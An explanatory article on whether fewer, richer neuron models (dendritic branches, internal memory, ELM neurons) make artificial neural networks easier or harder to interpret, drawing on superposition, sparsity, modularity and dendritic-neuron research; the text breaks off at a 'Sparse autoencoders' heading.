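# Whether richer units make artificial neural networks easier or harder to understand

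## What a unit is and what it means to understand a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many small processing elements, called units or neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers and gives out one. Engineers choose how the units connect and what arithmetic each unit performs, but they do not write the rules the network follows. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs are right. The trained network often works very well, but usually nobody can explain how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse-engineering trained networks into steps that a person can follow.

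Most artificial neural networks consist of a very large number of very simple units. Some researchers instead build networks from fewer, more elaborate units, often drawing on the biology of nerve cells. It is not obvious whether this makes a network easier to understand, because there are fewer parts to follow but each one does more and takes longer to describe.

### Simple units and richer ones

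The simple unit computes

h = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. The product w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. The bias b is a constant, and f is a fixed curve. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and a bias of −0.5, w·x + b is 0.5, and so is the output. If the second input rises to 3, w·x + b falls to −0.5 and the output is 0. The weights, bias and curve fully describe the unit, which has no parts and no memory. Neuroscientists call it a point neuron.

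Richer units add something to this recipe, and five additions matter here.

- Branches. Biological neurons receive many of their inputs on dendrites, tree-like extensions that can process signals locally. In the simplified version that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, use, each of K branches applies its own curve to its own weighted sum, dⱼ = σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), and the unit adds up the K results.
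- Internal state. The unit carries one or more numbers over from one time step to the next, so that its output depends on past inputs as well as present ones.
- Spikes. The unit accumulates input in an internal voltage and sends out a brief all-or-nothing pulse when the voltage crosses a threshold.
- Multiplication. The unit multiplies some of its inputs by one another, which allows one signal to scale another or shut it off.
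- Learned response curves. Training shapes the curve f along with the weights.

These overlap in practice. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Brenner, Hess and colleagues, 2022) gives each unit an internal state and a set of "dendritic branches". Every branch of a unit receives the same single number, so the branches add up to a learned response curve. The curve is a bent line, φ(z) = Σ αₖ max(0, z − θₖ), and training sets its slopes αₖ and thresholds θₖ.

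Counting parts does not settle the matter, because the result depends on whether one counts units or branches. In a small example from Wu and colleagues, a layer of eight simple units, each with eight inputs, has 64 weights. If every unit is given four branches and the number of weights stays at 64, as a matched comparison requires, the layer shrinks to four units with four inputs each (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). This halves the number of units but doubles the number of weighted sums that pass through a nonlinear function, from eight to sixteen.

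### Complete descriptions that explain nothing

"Understanding" also needs a definition. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have a complete description of any network they train, including every weight and operation, but still can't use it to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They argue that the description isn't compact enough. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparably short list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks for complicated tasks may have no short description at all, because most of what such a network contains is detail about a complicated world. If they are right, there is a limit to how much changing the unit can help, because the world stays just as complicated.

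Researchers who are more hopeful mean at least four things when they call a network understandable, each with its own measures. They may mean that single units have roles people can name, that few units and connections matter for any one input, that the network splits into separable parts, or that people can derive its behaviour from its equations.

### Units with nameable roles

Selectivity is how narrowly a unit responds. In a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of clothing, a class-specific unit responds to one kind, such as sandals, and a mixed-selective unit responds to several. A common measure of selectivity is entropy. To compute it, researchers count how often the unit is active for each class, divide each count by the total to get shares p₁ to p₁₀, and calculate H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A unit that responds equally to all ten classes has ten shares of 0.1 and scores log₂(10), about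 3.32 bits. One that responds equally to two classes scores 1 bit, and one that responds to a single class scores 0.

Small changes in how entropy is calculated can change what it measures. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) found that their dendritic networks were mostly mixed-selective, using an entropy with an eleventh category for the images on which a unit stays silent. With this category, a perfect sandal detector, silent on 90% of the images, scores about 0.47 bits; without it, the score would be 0. A unit that responds to a random 5% of every class scores about 0.45 bits, even though it is not selective at all. This version of entropy therefore depends on how often a unit is active as well as on how selective it is. Chavlis and Poirazi also used a cruder index, the number of classes for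 which a unit is active on more than 400 test images (roughly 40% of a class). This index avoids that problem but depends on the choice of cut-off.

A high score also doesn't mean that a unit has no nameable role. A unit that detected long sleeves might respond equally to pullovers, coats and shirts. It would score log₂(3), about 1.58 bits, but "long sleeves" would be a good name for it. The units that are hard to name are those that respond to unrelated things, which interpretability researchers call polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates polysemanticity with what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, but the sleeve detector is mixed-selective without being polysemantic. A measure based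 on class labels cannot distinguish such a unit from a polysemantic one.

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so single units take part in several unrelated features. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve.) In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this by training a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Directions packed that tightly interfere, because an active feature looks a little like its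 neighbours. The network can tolerate this because rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU filters out small amounts of interference.

If a design uses fewer, richer units but the task still requires the same features, the network has fewer dimensions in which to represent them. Other things being equal, this should tend to increase superposition. That matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to interpret individual units, but it may not matter much to researchers who instead use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of rarely active features.

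A unit with a clear name may still contribute little to a network's performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network's performance depended on it, and others in which manipulating nameable units changed the network's behaviour as expected. To tell which case applies, researchers must remove or alter the unit and see what happens.

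### Few parts at work at once

A large network is easier to follow if most of it is irrelevant to the input at hand. Two ratios partly measure this. Activation sparsity is high when few of the units are active for any one input, and connection sparsity is high when few of the possible connections are present. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, increased both in small language models trained on Python code. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights and about 1 in 4 activations are nonzero.

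Gao and colleagues then measured the size of circuits, which comes closer to measuring understanding. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as many components as they could while keeping the error below a set level. To delete a component, they froze its activity at its average value. The circuit is what remains, and its size is the number of connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections.

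Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they checked it by working out three of the circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same approach to single weights and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually.

Counting connections is also a weaker proxy for richer units, because it treats all components as equally easy to describe. That is reasonable when every unit computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. But if units have branches or memory, the count can fall simply because computation has moved from the connections into the units. A fair comparison would also have to count what is inside each unit.

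### Separable parts

Modularity is the division of a network into groups of units that do separable jobs, which would let a person study one group at a time. Structural modularity is modularity in the wiring. Its standard measure, Q, compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share expected if the same connections were placed at random. For two equal groups, fully connected inside and joined by a fraction p of the possible connections between them, Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]. This runs from 0, when every unit connects to every other, to 0.5, when the groups are completely separate. With one in ten of the possible cross-connections present, Q is about 0.41.

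Functional modularity can be seen only in what the groups do. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, measured it with a task that was easy to divide between two groups. Each group saw one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, the groups needed to exchange only a single bit. The researchers measured modularity in three ways: they trained a small extra network to read each digit off one group's activity, silenced a group and recorded the loss in accuracy, and checked whether a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's input changed.

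Even so, networks with Q above 0.4 specialised only weakly. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported that two of three measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than one in a hundred possible cross-connections present. These are toy networks, but they show that modular wiring does not guarantee modular function. This matters for networks of branched units, which look modular even before training because each branch feeds only its own unit.

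### Behaviour derived from equations

Tractability is how feasible it is to work out what a network does from its equations and weights, exactly or with an acceptable amount of effort. For recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at every time step, much of the work is finding fixed points. A fixed point is a state the network stays in once it reaches it, as long as the input does not change. A stable fixed point can serve as a stored memory or a settled decision.

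With ReLU curves, the fixed points can be calculated exactly, because a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero. Suppose a single state follows the rule zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ − max(0, zₜ₋₁) + 3. If z is positive, a fixed point must satisfy z = −0.5z + 3, which gives z = 2, consistent with the assumption. If z is negative, the equation becomes z = 0.5z + 3, which gives z = 6 and contradicts the assumption. The only fixed point is therefore 2, and it is stable because each step halves any small deviation from it. A larger network works the same way, with one set of linear equations for each pattern of positive and negative states. The number of patterns doubles with every added unit, so an exact method can still require a lot of computation. Brenner and colleagues nevertheless report finding all the fixed points of one trained network of this type in under a second on a single processor.

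Networks without feedback need a different measure of understanding. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using the amount of computation a proof requires. They trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and proved lower bounds on the accuracy of each. Checking every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the true accuracy, 99.9% on average. A proof that exploits how the network divides up its work needs only about 2²⁵ operations and still guarantees 95%. A shorter proof, at 2²¹ operations, guarantees 70%. The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. This measure is attractive for comparing unit types because it does not depend on what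 one decides to call a unit.

### How a design can gain on one count and lose on another

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that anyone making a claim about interpretability must first define it, and distinguished three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person could take the model's inputs and weights and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it can be proven to reach a unique solution.

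Lipton examined the common belief that linear models, which only compute weighted sums, are more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But a linear model with a great many inputs is too big to step through, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate. To match a deep network's accuracy, linear models also often need heavily processed inputs that mean nothing to a reader, so they are no longer decomposable either.

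The same criteria can be applied to richer units. The layer of eight simple units and its branched counterpart both have 64 weights, so a person stepping through either would do 64 multiplications, and simulatability barely changes. Decomposability could improve or worsen. Four units need names instead of eight, but the sum of a unit's four branch responses may not have a name, in which case there are sixteen branches to explain. Algorithmic transparency does not change, because gradient descent, the usual training method of adjusting weights in small steps, does not guarantee a unique solution for either layer.

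Internal state widens the gap between following a network's steps and predicting its behavior. A network of three units with memory is small enough to work through by hand, one time step at a time. But *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) lists recursion as a source of difficulty in its own right, because repeating even a simple nonlinear rule can produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Someone could check every step of a chaotic network and still be unable to predict its state a thousand steps later from a slightly rounded starting value.

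## Complexity inside units or more units: how one converts into the other

Whether a network has a few rich units or many simple ones depends partly on how an analyst draws it, because the analyst can draw every branch of a unit as a separate simple unit. The network computes the same thing either way, but each drawing makes different things easy to see.

### One bump, drawn two ways

Take a unit whose response to an input x is

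f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

A bump unit's output is zero for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to zero from x = 2 onward, so the unit detects values near 1. It adds up three ReLU branches with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 and slopes of 1, −2 and 1. Three simple units with the same thresholds can replace these branches if they receive the same input and their outgoing weights are in the proportion 1 : −2 : 1. For an input of 1.5, the simple units output 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The next unit receives 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5, the same as it would from the bump unit.

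If ten such units are connected so that each receives the outputs of all ten, including its own, the network has 100 weights. Each unit also has three slopes and three thresholds, which training can set separately for each unit, adding 60 internal numbers. The redrawn network has 30 simple units and 900 weights, but all of them follow from the same 160 numbers. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, and αⱼₗ is the slope of branch l in unit j, then the weight from that branch to every branch of unit i is wᵢⱼαⱼₗ. The three simple units that came from one bump unit therefore have identical incoming weights and differ only in their thresholds. Their outgoing weights are in the same proportions for every receiving unit.

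The rank of a table of weights is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Here the 30 rows form ten sets of three identical rows, so the rank is at most 10, and the 30 incoming signals produce only ten different sums. The table is in fact much more restricted than its rank implies, since it depends on only 130 numbers (100 weights and 30 slopes), while an arbitrary 30-by-30 table of rank 10 has 500 degrees of freedom. In a freely trained network of 30 simple units, the weights are not tied together in this way.

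| | Ten bump units | The same network as 30 simple units | 30 simple units, trained freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights between units | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Numbers that training can set | 160 | 160 | 930 |
| Highest possible rank | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| On/off patterns to check for fixed points | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

The last row shows a practical benefit of knowing about the ties. Thirty unrelated ReLUs have 2³⁰ on-off patterns. But the three branches of a bump unit share one input, so they switch on in order of their thresholds, and only four of their eight patterns can occur. Ten bump units therefore have at most 4¹⁰ patterns. Brenner and colleagues proved that this kind of rewriting is exact for their dendritic recurrent networks.

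The compact drawing puts the bump in one place, so a person can name it. In the wide drawing, each unit responds to every value above its threshold, so none responds specifically to values near 1, and the bump exists only in the proportions of the outgoing weights. An analyst who received the 30 units in shuffled order would have to work out which ones belong together, though their identical incoming weights would make this easy.

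Common measures of interpretability also depend on whether the network is drawn with bump units or simple units. At an input of 2.5, the bump unit outputs zero, but all three simple units are active and their contributions cancel (2.5 − 3 + 0.5 = 0). Activations therefore look sparser with bump units. Each connection between bump units becomes nine between simple units, which inflates circuit size. Connection sparsity stays the same, because deleting one of 100 weights between bump units means deleting nine of 900 between simple units.

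Deletion experiments can mislead in the wide drawing. The third simple unit keeps the response to values near 1 from extending to large inputs. If an analyst removes it, an input of 5 produces 5 − 8 = −3 instead of the intact bump's 0, and the analyst could naturally but wrongly conclude that the unit handles large inputs.

All the parts of the wide drawing are of one kind, so the standard tools work on every part, and an analyst can examine each branch separately. These advantages matter when the response curve is irregular, with a dozen bends and no obvious name, rather than a neat bump.

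Converting simple units into richer ones usually fails. To merge 30 simple units into ten rich ones of this type, an analyst needs sets of three with identical incoming weights and proportional outgoing weights, and nothing in unconstrained training favors such sets. So choosing a richer unit rules out most of the networks that training could otherwise have reached, as well as changing how the network is drawn.

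Other kinds of richness convert less neatly. A slowly fading memory becomes a simple unit that feeds its output back to itself (or a pair of ReLUs, if the memory can go negative). ReLUs can only approximate multiplication. One way is to use the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4 and approximate each square with straight segments that join points on its curve. If the segments have equal length along the x-axis, it takes five to approximate x² to within 0.01 between 0 and 1, and doubling the number of segments only cuts the error to a quarter.

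### How many simple units make a nerve cell

Neuroscientists have long described single neurons as networks. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, built a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the mammalian forebrain. When they activated dozens of synapses (the contacts through which a neuron receives input) across its dendrites, a simple formula predicted the cell's firing rate. In the formula, each of the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches passes its own inputs through an S-shaped curve. A second layer then turns the branches' outputs into the cell's response. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* identifies this second layer with the threshold at the cell body. On this account, one branched cell converts into a few dozen simple units and one output unit. But the formula predicts only the average firing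 rate, not the timing of individual spikes.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at its cell body and whether it would fire. They first tried the method on a textbook spiking neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit was enough, and they could read from its weights how quickly the neuron's voltage decays.

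For the detailed cell, though, ordinary fully connected networks failed, however deep or wide. A temporally convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every point along the time axis, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.991; this is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without (0.5 is guessing). The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a web page from the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the three work, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 point neurons based on this result.

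Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which are channels at synapses whose current depends on the local voltage and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units matched the cell just as well (AUC 0.991, 95.0% of the variance). This smaller network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, the farthest part of the dendritic tree, which suggests that those inputs need NMDA receptors to have much influence on the cell body.

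Converting a rich unit into a network of simpler ones can make it easier to understand if the part being converted is small enough. Beniaguev and colleagues also modelled a single dendritic branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors, and four hidden units were enough to reproduce its effect on the cell body. Each unit had a role that a person can describe. One added up recent inputs near the cell body, another added up recent inputs far from it, a third responded most to sequences running inwards along the branch, and the fourth combined prolonged distant input with precisely timed nearby input. On test sequences, the network's predictions of peak voltage correlated at 0.99 with the simulation, compared with 0.86 for a hand-made index of direction. For the whole cell, the researchers interpreted mainly the first of the network's seven layers and described the rest as combining what it extracts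 in different ways.

Beniaguev and colleagues also note that a brain differs from a deeper network of point neurons in how it learns. In their account, learning changes only the first layer of each cell's equivalent network, where the synapses are, while the deeper layers represent the cell's physics and stay fixed. A cortex redrawn as point neurons would therefore have a great many weights, but learning could adjust far fewer of them, much like the 900 weights that follow from 160 numbers.

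Beniaguev and colleagues stress that several hundred point neurons is only an upper bound, because a different search might have found a smaller network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) soon found one. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, they designed a unit, the ELM neuron, with slowly fading memories of its own, which the convolutional network lacks. The convolutional network had about 10 million trainable parameters. The ELM neuron passed the same threshold of 0.991 with about 53,000, and a version that first sums neighbouring inputs into branches needed about 8,000. The parameter count fell by a factor of more than a thousand for the same cell, so the number of simple units needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on what the imitating network has built in.

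The same measure is more informative for comparing cells, if the network imitating them stays the same. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of equal size predict the spikes of human cells less accurately than those of rat cells at every network depth tested.

### Does a neuron use its complexity?

A cell capable of complicated computation may rarely perform it. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, simulated a pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex and adjusted its inputs until the activity in its dendrites resembled recordings from living mice. With spikes switched off, they fitted simplified models of increasing complexity to the voltage at the cell body. A single weighted sum of the inputs over time, passed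 through one curve for the entire cell, explained about 90% of the variance. A hierarchy of 23 subunits in six layers raised this to only 91.5%.

The results were similar in a simulated hippocampal cell, where one subunit explained over 90% and five subunits over 95%. Sending each input through two parallel channels, one fast (about 6 milliseconds) and one slow (about 26), helped more than going from one subunit to 23. On this evidence, a cortical neuron under natural conditions is closer to a simple unit with good timing than to a deep network. The dendrites still matter, because their active ion channels make the response to each input larger and longer-lasting.

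These results are compatible with those of Beniaguev and colleagues, who studied a different cell, used random inputs and also predicted spikes. The disagreement is about whether the last few percent of the variance matter. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found that they matter, at least in a simulated hippocampal cell. Two layers of subunits explained 96% of the variance in voltage, as much as deep networks did. But all these models missed spikelets, small jumps in voltage that arrive at the cell body when a branch produces a spike of its own. Spikelets add little to the variance but strongly influence when the cell fires. A single curve was enough to predict everything else, but predicting spikelets required several subunits with internal dynamics, and even those explained less than 70% of the spikelet signal.

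Kim and colleagues also found that AUC-type scores could not distinguish predictions with dendritic spikes from predictions without them, because the great majority of milliseconds contain no spike. This is a reason for caution about the scores of 0.991. In Spieler and colleagues' tests, a basic integrate-and-fire neuron with 1,280 parameters scored 0.912 on the layer 5 cell even though it predicted the voltage badly.

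If a rich unit is replaced with a simpler stand-in to make a network readable, the stand-in may explain 96% of the unit's activity and still mispredict the rare events that determine what the rest of the network receives.

### The ELM neuron's equations

The ELM neuron is useful beyond neuroscience because its designer can make it as simple or as complicated as desired. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, use a slightly modified version, which updates itself at each time step t as follows:

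bₜ = c · branch_sum(w_s ⊙ zₜ)

Δmₜ = tanh(MLP[bₜ, κ_m ⊙ mₜ₋₁])

mₜ = κ_m ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − κ_λ) ⊙ Δmₜ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the first line, the neuron multiplies its inputs zₜ by their weights w_s, adds up the results within each branch and scales the sums by a constant c. In the second, a small ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) takes the branch sums and the faded memories and computes a proposed change, which tanh keeps between −1 and 1. The third line fades the old memories and adds part of the proposed change.

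Each memory has its own fixed timescale τ, with κ_m = exp(−1/τ) and κ_λ = exp(−λ/τ). For a timescale of 25 steps and λ = 5, the value used in the study, a memory keeps 96% of its previous value at each step and adds 18% of the proposed change. The neuron then combines its memories into one number, subtracts a running average of that number and passes the result through a ReLU:

aₜ = max(0, b + w_r·mₜ − rₜ)

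Here w_r holds the readout weights, b is a constant and rₜ is the running average. The subtraction makes the neuron respond mainly to recent changes. The neuron's only output is the number aₜ.

An ELM neuron of the standard size in the language experiments has 15 memories and an MLP with 30 hidden units. Each neuron has 46 nonlinear steps (30 in the MLP, 15 in the tanh and one at the output), so a layer of 1,024 neurons has about 47,000. An analyst who named all 1,024 outputs would still have to explain most of the computation. The original ELM neuron's designers did not intend its individual parameters to have a biophysical meaning. Their findings came from removing parts of the neuron. For example, it needed between 10 and 20 memories and a hidden layer in its MLP to imitate the layer 5 cell accurately, but plain addition was good enough within a branch.

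### Dividing a fixed budget

In the May 2026 study, Spieler and colleagues asked how best to allocate a fixed number of trainable parameters. A layer of N neurons, each with kₑ internal parameters and k_c input weights, has P = N(kₑ + k_c) trainable parameters. The researchers varied N, kₑ and k_c separately in recurrent networks on two tasks. In one, the network receives two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and outputs their sum. In the other, it predicts the next character of Wikipedia text.

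Adding neurons, making each neuron more complex and adding connections each improved performance when the parameter budget could grow. With the budget fixed, the best networks fell between many simple neurons and a few complex ones, and performance dropped steeply when the neurons were either very few or very small. On the text task, the best split at the smaller budget was 512 neurons with 15 memories each. At four times that budget, it was 1,024 neurons with 25 memories each, so both the number of neurons and their complexity increased. A neuron with 15 memories has about 3,200 parameters, of which 750 are input weights, while a simple unit with the same connections would have 751 parameters in total.

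A broader search produced a rule of thumb that the number of memories per neuron should grow with the square root of the number of neurons. Following this rule gave results close to the best on both tasks over roughly a thousandfold range of network sizes. For the text task, the rule gives 18 memories per neuron at 1,024 neurons.

To explain the optimum, Spieler and colleagues treated each neuron as a noisy channel that carries some information about the task. Their formula for the information in a layer is

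I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s · i^(−β)), summed from i = 1 to N, with N = P/(kₑ + k_c)

s = min((γkₑ)^α, 1/q)

Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio of a neuron. It rises with the neuron's internal parameters at a rate set by α, up to a ceiling of 1/q. The constant γ converts parameters into effective ones. The exponent β describes redundancy, since the neurons' activity partly overlaps and each further independent direction in the layer's activity carries less signal. Larger neurons increase s but leave fewer terms in the sum, and the best split balances these two effects.

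The measured values show that returns diminish quickly both for making neurons more complex and for adding more of them. With α at 0.072, doubling a neuron's internal parameters improves its signal-to-noise ratio by about 5%. With β at 1.17, the tenth direction carries about 7% as much signal as the first. Fitted jointly to 103 network configurations, the formula tracked performance closely (a correlation of 0.98). It predicted performance about equally well when the constants were measured separately and the conversion from information to performance was calibrated at one budget, then applied to others. However, the formula describes ELM networks and leaves out recurrence and training, and its constants would differ for other units and tasks.

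Spieler and colleagues also found a best split when they fixed the amount of computation per time step instead of the number of parameters, and the curve looked essentially the same. When they fixed training time at nine hours, the optimum moved towards fewer, larger neurons. Graphics processors handle a few large matrix operations faster than many small ones, so networks with fewer, larger neurons completed more training steps. Preliminary tests on transformers also showed a best split between the number of attention heads (parallel components that move information between positions in the text) and their size, but the best size stayed at about 16 dimensions per head as the budget grew, and the extra parameters went into more heads.

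Spieler and colleagues measured performance, but did not test whether the best-performing networks were easier to understand than the others. Even the smallest neurons in the study have memory, so it contains no matched comparison with ordinary simple units. Training did reduce the share of neurons active at any moment from about 50% to about 10%. A small penalty on activity strengthened this effect but was not necessary for it. For a designer who wants fewer units for the sake of interpretability, the useful result is that moderately richer units can improve performance with the same resources, while using only a handful of very complex neurons makes it much worse.

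### How many signals pass between units

Redrawing a network changes the number of units but not the rank, which is the number of separate signals that its weights can carry. Carrying more signals takes more energy. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. They argue that dendritic branches help mainly by reducing this memory traffic and not, as many researchers had believed, by letting a network learn more with the same number of parameters.

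Wu and colleagues' branched units are tied differently from the bump units, because each branch has its own incoming weights. In their small example, four units with four branches each match a layer of eight simple units in number of weights. Redrawn with simple units, the branched version has 16 units per layer and 256 weights between one layer and the next. The four branches of a unit share a single output, so their outgoing weights are identical and only 64 of the 256 can vary independently. The rank of the weight table is at most 4, compared with 8 for the ordinary layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that branched layers may work well because they act as low-rank approximations of larger weight tables, but they have not confirmed this.

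To test the idea at scale, they rebuilt ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with 4, 16 or 64 branches per unit and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They kept the number of parameters constant by shrinking the layers to a half, a quarter or an eighth of their original width. Accuracy stayed about the same down to a quarter of the original width. The pattern was similar after they removed 85% of the weights. They reached the same conclusion in further experiments with transformers and speech recognition.

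When the network is a quarter as wide, an analyst who reads only the signals between layers has a quarter as many to read, but one who traces every step has four times as many weighted sums to follow. The individual branch responses are also hard to recover from the output, because adding them usually loses information about which branch responded.

The loss of accuracy below a quarter suggests that a task needs a certain number of separate signals between layers, however much computation the units do internally. Superposition probably increases near that limit. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and communication costs but did not examine what the remaining signals represent.

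## Wide networks of simple units and the tools for analysing them

When a task needs many separate signals, the most direct way to supply them is to add more simple units, as almost all large networks do. Every unit follows the same known rule, h = f(w·x + b), so an analyst doesn't have to explain each one before starting. Everything the network has learned lies in its weights and the activity they produce, and both are tables of numbers. A tool that works on one layer will therefore run on other layers, and often on other networks, whereas a richer unit may need new tools.

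Weights between simple units are also easy to define. If the sending unit's activity rises by 1, the receiving unit's weighted sum changes by exactly the weight between them, whatever the rest of the input is. For this reason, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats weights as the natural starting point for a description that holds in every context, like the text of a computer program. The main obstacle to reading a network this way is superposition.

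### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

With five features and two hidden units, W has five columns, each an arrow in a plane that represents one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so each output measures how far h points along one feature's arrow.

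The pentagon arrangement is easy to work out by hand. Let the arrows be 72° apart with a length of 1.203, and let every bias be −0.447. These values recover a single feature of strength 1 perfectly. (Training would settle on slightly different ones, to balance the errors in the other rows.)

| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1, at full strength | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, at half strength | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
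| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The worst error is in the last row, where features 1 and 3 partly cancel and what remains points towards feature 2. The output therefore includes an absent feature and omits both of the present ones. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 8% of inputs. This rises to 81% of inputs when each feature is present half the time, which is why the network kept only two features when they were common.

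Neither hidden unit has a role we can name. If feature 1's arrow lies along the first unit's axis, that unit's activity is 1.20, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37 for features 1 to 5. A reading of 0.37 could mean feature 2, feature 5 or a weak feature 1. But each arrow still corresponds to one feature, so most tools look for directions (patterns of activity across units) instead of studying units one by one.

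### What extra width does

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the effect of width in the same toy network, with all features equally important. Let n be the number of features, m the width and r the number of features the network represents. If r is no larger than m, every represented feature can have a direction at right angles to the rest, and there is no superposition. If r is between m and n, the directions overlap and some features are not represented. If r equals n and m is smaller, the network represents every feature, using overlapping directions.

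A layer with as many units as features can therefore represent them all without superposition. But nobody knows how many features a language model represents, and a wide layer does not automatically devote one unit to each. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this with 35 small language models trained on simple children's stories. They varied the number of units per layer, and in most of the models they kept only the 8 to 64 most active units in each layer on at a time. To score a unit, they had another language model describe the texts that activate it. That model then used only the description to guess which of 20 new texts would activate the unit, a task on which random guessing scores 0.5.

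| Units per layer | Units active at once | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the layers 32 times wider raised the score by only 0.10, while limiting activity raised it by a further 0.20. The limited model predicts text about as well as the model with 1,024 units per layer, so it needed eight times the width to make up for the limit. On this evidence, width helps mainly because it makes activation sparsity affordable. (Strictly speaking, the limit makes a unit's output depend on its neighbours, which the formula for a simple unit does not allow. But the same rule applies to every unit and adds nothing inside it.)

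Korznikov and colleagues then deliberately produced superposition by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. When a given unit in the small layer was active, about 150 of the sparse layer's units accounted for 80% of that layer's average activity. One unit in the small layer combined four unrelated roles, including body parts after the word "own" and expressions of time after "upon". The features came from training on text, whereas the experimenters had made up those in the toy models of 2022.

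### Sparse autoencoders

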